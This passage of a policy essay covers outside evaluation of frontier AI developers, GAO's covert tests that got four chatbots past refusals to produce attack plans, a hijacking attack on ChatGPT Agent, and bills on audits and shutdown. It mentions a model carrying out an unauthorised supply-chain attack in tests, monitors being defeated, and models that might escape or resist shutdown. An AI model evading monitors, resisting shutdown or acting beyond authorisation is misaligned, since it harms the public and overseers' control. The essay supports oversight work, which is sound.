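- that models haven't attempted it during internal use;
- that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Six Apollo staff will work on this for four months and publish two reports.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including any that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and change direction as it learns more. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, was still under discussion in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Transluce will assess whether OpenAI's tests of a model's behaviour after training are good enough. In 2027 it also plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Outsiders normally can't observe a developer making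 that decision, so this could be the most informative of the four projects.

Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training to help OpenAI find and correct faults. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but a legislator shouldn't count it as a check on OpenAI's claims.

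Apollo's terms at OpenAI and METR's at Anthropic are the easiest to compare, because each organisation has six people inside.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's models, incidents, safety practices and handling of risk | Four claims about subversion, for models and periods that OpenAI agrees to |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
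| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model design | Information whose release would be insecure, technically impractical or a threat to intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Control over publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Apollo reaches its own conclusions; OpenAI can redact the evidence behind them |
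| Explaining redactions | METR can describe them and argue that they are unjustified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the monitoring records. Without such records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding. But requests for confirmation also reveal which subjects employees have been discussing with the evaluators, which could discourage them from talking.

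### The dispute over "employee-like access"

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment and spoke of "employee-like access" for evaluators. Several safety researchers think the November terms break this promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where an evaluator might find problems that nobody had thought to mention.

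OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from the promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He called Altman's words "an awkward overpromise" and argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, rather than being hired for one specific job.

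OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a procedure for asking OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company describes the access as "deep" and says it covers model versions from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. It also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

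Mowshowitz accepts that the programme may satisfy the Accord, and is glad that credible organisations will be inside OpenAI though no law required it. But he agrees with the critics that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement didn't mention. The critics have the better case, because Altman had chosen the standard himself and Anthropic had granted something close to it a month earlier, even if the lack of an industry standard explains why companies' terms differ. OpenAI could still keep the pledge if it treats these four projects as a first stage.

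One advantage of a narrow scope is that readers should be able to see whether Apollo answered each question. It has committed to assessing four specific claims, and it will state in its reports which questions it couldn't assess. An evaluator with six staff who were free to choose their own questions could produce an interesting report without settling any particular claim.

### Testing by the British and American institutes

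Government testers have worked with developers for longer than the embedded evaluators have. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American centre examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The centre found two previously unknown security flaws and at first thought that OpenAI's protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

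The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of models, some with protections removed, along with internal policy documents and monitors that exposed a model's reasoning. The two sides met weekly, and the institute filed more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, which led OpenAI to retrain models and change how it enforced its rules. An attacker would have none of this help. Barnett and Thiergart argued that, in testing generally, a tester's failure to get past safeguards is much more reassuring when the tester has such advantages.

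Both accounts come from OpenAI, which chose the examples and reported a good outcome in each. The institutes have also published less flattering results, such as the British institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack. In this case, government testing gave readers evidence they wouldn't have had from the company's own tests.

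Governments can also draw on police and intelligence knowledge that private reviewers lack. But neither institute can apply this knowledge to an unreleased model unless the company agrees to hand the model over.

### The covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT without asking the developers' permission or telling them. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* notes that this departed from GAO's usual reviews of government programmes.

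According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO investigators randomly assigned two of four chatbots to a scenario about killing many people and the other two to one about damaging the electricity grid. At first, all four refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. After consulting experts and doing their own research, they judged the resulting plans "largely viable". GAO released its report on 18 November but kept the prompts and methods secret and didn't reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

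The tests leave several questions open, and GAO acknowledged most of the limits:

- It ran one test on each chatbot, which is too few for statistical conclusions.
- The chatbots faced different scenarios, so nobody can rank them from the results.
- The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together.
- They checked whether the information could help with planning, without testing every instruction or showing that an attack would succeed.
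- The results describe the versions on sale in the spring.

The plans also had faults. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date when no event was scheduled.

The most important objection came from Anthropic, which said GAO hadn't shown that the chatbots gave any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring a difference in speed was outside its remit. Without a comparison group like the one in Hong and colleagues' trial, the tests can't show how much risk the chatbots add.

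OpenAI complained that GAO hadn't consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. It also reran the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI ran the check itself. Prompts that worked on an old model may also be a poor test of a new one, because an investigator who met a refusal from Astra would have tried something else.

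These limits do little to weaken GAO's narrower conclusion, because one success is enough to show that a determined person can get past a safeguard. People with no inside help succeeded in all four attempts, which suggests that getting past the safeguards wasn't especially hard in the spring of 2026. GAO also learned how the companies responded to suspicious use. One suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO couldn't tell whether that was a precaution or an error. A developer can't provide this kind of evidence if it knows about a test in advance, because its staff may be watching for the tester.

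### Who pays, who lets the reviewer in, and who can stop

Like the factories in Gujarat, AI developers choose their own reviewers, and CNA reports that experts worry about this. Payment is less of a problem with METR, which relies on donations and takes no money for its reviews. But Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens (credits for using them), according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR would find its research much harder without this help.

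Access matters more to METR than money. A reviewer that offends a developer may not see the next model, and its knowledge of the company will soon be out of date. Its staff therefore have a motive to soften their conclusions even if nobody asks them to, and rules about redactions would not reveal that they had. They might also be too lenient out of a more respectable concern that a quarrel would end the access that lets them do some good.

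METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because it has evidently kept its access so far despite harsh reviews. In May it wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and over the following months Anthropic gave it 11 weeks of internal data and then six desks. In November, just before Anthropic planned to sell shares, METR wrote that the company's public report understated the speed of its research. But Anthropic offered embedded access when it was under heavy public pressure over the break-ins, and it might be less patient in a quieter year. A less prominent reviewer would also be easier to drop.

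METR's repeated agreement that the overall risk was low is harder to interpret. METR could have agreed because Anthropic was right, or because it criticises reasoning freely but hesitates to contradict the conclusion. Its published reasons favour the first explanation, since it named the other evidence that persuaded it. However, a developer could probably deceive its reviewer under most of these arrangements, because the reviewer relies on documents and data that the developer selected.

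The outside reviewers at OpenAI have different interests. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it may receive another offer. Apollo has published joint research with OpenAI, so its staff know the company's models well but may also have to judge work that resembles their own.

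The British and American government institutes don't depend on a developer's money to survive, but they would lose early access to its models if it stopped cooperating, so they have some of the same reasons to be tactful. GAO had the least to fear from the companies because it needed only ordinary accounts, but it also saw no more than a customer could. A state that assigned reviewers and guaranteed their access could remove much of the pressure to be agreeable. Until one does, Apollo's staff will write their reports knowing that OpenAI will decide after four months whether to invite them back.

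## How much weight should policy give to a developer's own findings?

Even after a good outside review, governments still have to decide how far to rely on the developer. In December 2026, people who had seen much the same evidence gave five different answers. Some would let developers decide how to respond to their own findings. Some would require developers to disclose their findings, and then check what they disclose. Some want licensed reviewers to verify the findings, and some want a government agency to test each model before it goes on sale. Others would not base policy on model tests at all.

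### Leave the response to developers

President Trump is the most powerful supporter of leaving the response to the companies. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged "self-policing" and sees the industry as critical to global competition and the American stock market. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes investors and founders in San Francisco welcoming this approach.

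The White House has opposed even a bill that mainly required disclosure. Utah's HB 286 would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told a state senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The best argument for self-policing is that developers know their models best and can act within hours. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra the day after its tests produced alarming results, and it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. No official ordered either step. A legislature would have needed months and might have written the wrong precaution into law.

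The best objection to self-policing is that most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. In the invented example of the delay rule, a company that counted only its own gains and losses would release a model at any risk below 50%, but the cut-off was 5% when everyone's gains and losses were counted. A conscientious company might choose the 5% cut-off, but under self-policing nobody can make a careless company use it.

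OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for more than self-policing. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports a federal bill, and Anthropic has drafted its own.

### Trust but verify

The Carnegie guide that Ziosi co-wrote calls California's approach "trust but verify", and credits Bommasani and colleagues with outlining it first. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then verify the companies' claims. According to the guide, this combines "flexibility with independent accountability".

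Much of the guide concerns how to carry out SB 53, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The choice of which companies to cover could alone decide whether the law works. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* points out that the efficiency of training often doubles every 16 months. At that pace, after 32 months a developer could match a model at the legal threshold with a quarter of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model.

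The guide discloses that some contributors moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, that Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins went to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and that Marta Ziosi went to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Another writer, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside assessors.

The most striking of these moves is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move to Anthropic. He helped lead the 2025 California report, co-wrote the guide to carrying out the resulting law, and now speaks for a company that the law regulates. These moves don't show that the guide is biased, and the guide lists them, so readers can take them into account.

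Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, likes SB 53 for a different reason. The law requires no approval before release, so companies can experiment while the state learns which risks are real. But the group fears that reporting will become "bureaucratic sludge", because developers must file regular summaries even when nothing has changed. Officials could reduce this by asking developers what has changed since the last summary and what evidence would overturn their conclusion.

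The strongest objection is that an official could read an accurate report of a serious danger and have no power to act on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter federal rules, complains that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found, and that enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

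The Carnegie guide accepts part of this criticism. It says California should go beyond SB 53 by strengthening outside assessment, getting better information on serious incidents and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research.

### Make licensed bodies verify the findings

Supporters of compulsory verification want someone other than the developer to judge whether a finding is sound. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California compares self-policing to "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee. Her institute wants audits for every frontier developer.

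California passed two laws in 2026 to create a supply of qualified reviewers. One of them, AB 1405, sets up a public register of people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, also describes minimum standards for the audits themselves.

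SB 813 covers a more demanding kind of reviewer, the independent verification organisation, which assesses a model for safety and risk. It became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called these organisations "super-auditors" because they could judge whether a model went well beyond the legal minimum. The state's Government Operations Agency must certify them by 1 January 2028, though Newsom has ordered it to work faster.

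### California's recommendations of November 2026

On 18 November, Newsom announced recommendations that would make developers use these reviewers. The Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

Under the plan, California would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, so a company could no longer comply by following its own weak framework. Licensed reviewers would test models throughout training, development and use. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that these reviewers would have to give regulators their unredacted findings.

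In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin explains that companies would have to prove that they meet the standards. If a company couldn't, a court could forbid it to develop its models further until it did. Wiblin presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, and is campaigning for the plan.

The plan has several other parts:

- **Choosing reviewers.** The state could revoke a reviewer's licence for lack of independence or skill. It would also consider having officials assign reviewers, so that companies no longer choose them.
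- **Incidents.** Developers would have two days to report most serious incidents, down from 15. They would have to report any loss of control, even if it harmed nobody.
- **Whistleblowers.** Legal protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- **Automated research.** Every quarter, companies would report how much computing power they devote to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.
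- **Shutdown.** Each company would need a tested plan for switching off its models, including if a model resisted or copied itself elsewhere. In an emergency, the state could order a shutdown if the company failed to act.

A shutdown order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

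Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics of a similar requirement in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, complained that a full shutdown was technically infeasible and would hinder open-source development. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, so the objection is strongest for companies that publish their models for anyone to run.

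None of these proposals is law. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but Wiblin points out that his statement left out the cap on automated research. Companies might challenge a new law on the grounds that it violates free speech or due process, or that it regulates activity outside California.

A law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgent measure could take effect immediately but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority but would take effect about three months after the session ended. Legislators may therefore have to accept a weaker law if they want it to start sooner.

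The plan also covers only catastrophic risk. CalMatters reports that reviewers trained for this work are expected to be able to test for other harms later, such as discrimination.

### Whether a licensed reviewer can be independent

A licensed reviewer may still want to please the company it reviews. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that reviewers are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers to keep their access to future work. METR takes no payment for its reviews, but The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

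California's idea of assigning reviewers resembles the successful trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, but those auditors also received a fixed fee from a central fund. The California plan includes a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay their auditors, which implies that the companies would still pay them directly. If so, the state would be adopting only part of what worked in Gujarat.

There may also be too few reviewers. Wiblin, who wants the plan to pass, says there aren't yet enough qualified people to examine every company in depth. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A small team can still be useful. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat some of Anthropic's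 internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

The state could license weak reviewers to fill the gap, but the public might then trust their findings too much. Licensing only the best reviewers would force developers to wait for them.

### Have the state test models and approve their release

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks private reviewers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act.

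Their bill would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model before releasing it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly another 30, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

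Review by the NSA addresses the developer's conflict of interest most directly, because the NSA doesn't sell the model or depend on the company's goodwill for access. The agency also has intelligence that private reviewers lack.

The main objection is that the government may not have the people to assess models well. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but under the bill it would also have to assess biological weapons. Governments have to compete with developers for a small group of experts. An understaffed agency might miss its deadlines, and the bill would then let through models that it had not finished checking.

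A review would also delay useful models. Two months is a long delay, given that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. Some companies already release models late in Europe and Britain, or not at all, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI. But a review could begin before the model is otherwise ready for sale. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and a 30-day government review could have taken place in that time with little extra delay.

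Approval before release also comes too late to prevent some of the danger. An agent could escape during testing or internal use, months before anyone submitted the model for approval. California's plan covers more of this period because its reviewers would begin during training.

### The other federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act combines disclosure, audits and emergency powers. Its first sponsors in July included Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes this bill and several of the others below, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) covers Anthropic's draft bill.

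| Proposal | Main requirement | When officials could stop a model | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports | The commerce secretary could restrict development, internal use or release if there were an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced; Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | Government tests before release | Release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations | Introduced; with House committees |
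| Anthropic's draft | Safety plans, public reports and regular review by registered outsiders | A federal judge could halt a model at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A working means of shutdown | The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents | Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligent AI | Advanced development would pause until a new federal safety agency existed | Introduced in both houses |

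Anthropic's draft protects developers much more than California's plan does. Under the draft, outside evaluators would have to warn the Commerce Department of an imminent danger within 72 hours. Officials would then have to persuade a judge before they could stop the model, while California could act first and defend its decision in court afterwards. No federal agency except the Commerce Department could suspend a model. Anthropic has a direct interest in these limits, because the department ordered it to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June. A judge could prevent a political or mistaken order, but even a few days' wait could be too long if a model had already escaped.

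The federal bills could also weaken state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That would rule out much of California's plan. Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. She may proceed without Obernolte, according to a report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

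Technology companies have a reasonable case for a single national standard. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, argues that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, who wrote a Utah bill, objects to a proposed three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

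The president would probably veto any strong federal bill. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators in January, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators. He thinks whistleblower protection, incident reporting and shutdown requirements might get that much support. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

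### Do not rest policy on model tests

One reason to give tests less weight is that harm depends on who uses a model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Several proposals follow this reasoning, though not all their sponsors reject testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack them, and Trahan has a similar bill. Gottheimer wants more money for the federal agency that helps protect hospitals, water systems and power grids.

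Strengthening defences makes a hospital safer whether the attacker uses Claude, a Chinese model or no AI at all, and nobody has to decide first whether a model has crossed a threshold. British financial regulators did something similar in May when they told firms to fix their software faster but imposed no new rules on developers.

Better defences would help whatever the tests found, but they can't replace a warning about a particular model, because defenders still need to know what is coming. Bank supervisors acted quickly because Anthropic told them what Mythos could do. Lawsuits can't replace such a warning either, since they come only after the harm.

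The other reason is that no current test can show that a very capable model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart saw no clear way to know whether testers had brought out everything a model could do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the attempt to build superintelligence to "playing Russian roulette". Senator Bernie Sanders proposes to ban superintelligence permanently. Irreplaceable, a new campaign group, wants to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws.

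A policy that relies on tests with an unknown error rate is hard to defend if a mistake could kill everyone. But tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because one successful attack is enough to show danger. A government that ignored test results would lose this more reliable evidence of danger.

Sanders' bill would itself require tests of whether a model meets its criteria for superintelligence, which include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Existing models may already meet some of these criteria, so the scope of the ban would depend on how many a model had to meet. A halt in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

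### A rule that treats alarm and reassurance differently

Policymakers could give more weight to a developer's alarming findings than to its reassuring ones, because a developer usually has more to gain from false reassurance than from a false alarm. They could act on an alarming finding at once and ask for a second opinion on a reassuring one.

| The developer's finding | What happens at once | What it takes to relax precautions |
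|---|---|---|
| It can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold | It restricts the dangerous uses and tells the regulator | An outside reviewer sees the full evidence and agrees that the model is below the threshold |
| It confirms that the model has crossed the threshold | It also stops wider release and tightens control of internal use | An outside reviewer tests the safeguards and finds them good enough |
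| It concludes that the model is below the threshold | Existing precautions stay in place | An outside reviewer agrees |

Suppose a developer already sells a model called Heron. On 1 March, its staff find that Heron may be able to significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. They aren't sure, but the developer restricts biology requests to approved users that day.

On 15 March the staff discover that Heron had seen the test questions during training. They run a new test and conclude that the alarm was false. Under this rule, the company can't yet lift the restrictions. A reviewer chosen by the state examines the evidence, runs further tests and, on 14 April, agrees that the alarm was false.

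If the restrictions cost society $3 million a day in lost benefits, the false alarm costs $132 million over 44 days, including $90 million for the 30-day wait for the reviewer. If a disaster would cause $20 billion of harm, the wait is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.45 percentage points ($90 million ÷ $20 billion). If the reviewer catches half of the developer's mistakes, the chance of disaster without a review would have to be above 0.9% for the wait to be worthwhile.

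Delays in finding a reviewer would make the rule much more expensive. A 90-day wait would cost $270 million, and the review would have to lower the chance of disaster by more than 1.35 percentage points to be worth it. A deadline would help, but the clock should start only when the developer has handed over all the evidence. Otherwise a developer could get its restrictions lifted by answering slowly.

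False alarms could also be common. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 90 of the 160 alarms from the developer's test were false. The first precautions should therefore be narrow and easy to reverse. Restricting biology requests would leave most of Heron's customers unaffected, while withdrawing the model would stop everyone from using it.

If the first alarm had been correct, the rule would have protected people starting on 1 March. A rule that required an outsider to confirm the danger first would have left the model unrestricted until the review ended.

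### The temptation not to look

This rule gives developers a reason to avoid finding anything alarming. Suppose the company bears $1 million of the $3 million daily cost. A false alarm then costs it $44 million. If the test raises an alarm for 16% of models, as in the earlier example, a company that runs it loses about $7 million on average, compared with nothing if it skips the test. The average loss is higher if some alarms are true and the restrictions last longer.

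The obvious remedy is to treat a missing test like an alarming result. If Heron's developer skipped the biology test, the restrictions would apply until it ran the test and a reviewer accepted the result. Skipping the test would cost the developer $365 million a year, so it would be much better off running the test.

The company might then put little effort into the test. A reviewer who read only the results could miss this, so reviewers also need to test the model themselves. State standards could specify the minimum effort, as long as officials update them when models improve.

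Developers could also delay confirming a danger, as OpenAI had the opportunity to do with Astra. Heron's restrictions therefore begin when its developer can't rule out the danger.

Employees might still avoid putting their worries in writing. Protecting staff and contractors who report concerns would help, as would a safe harbour for companies whose warnings turn out to be wrong.

The rule would work poorly if only one company followed it. During the 44 days when Heron's developer restricted biology requests, its customers could switch to a competitor that had never run the test and whose model was just as dangerous.
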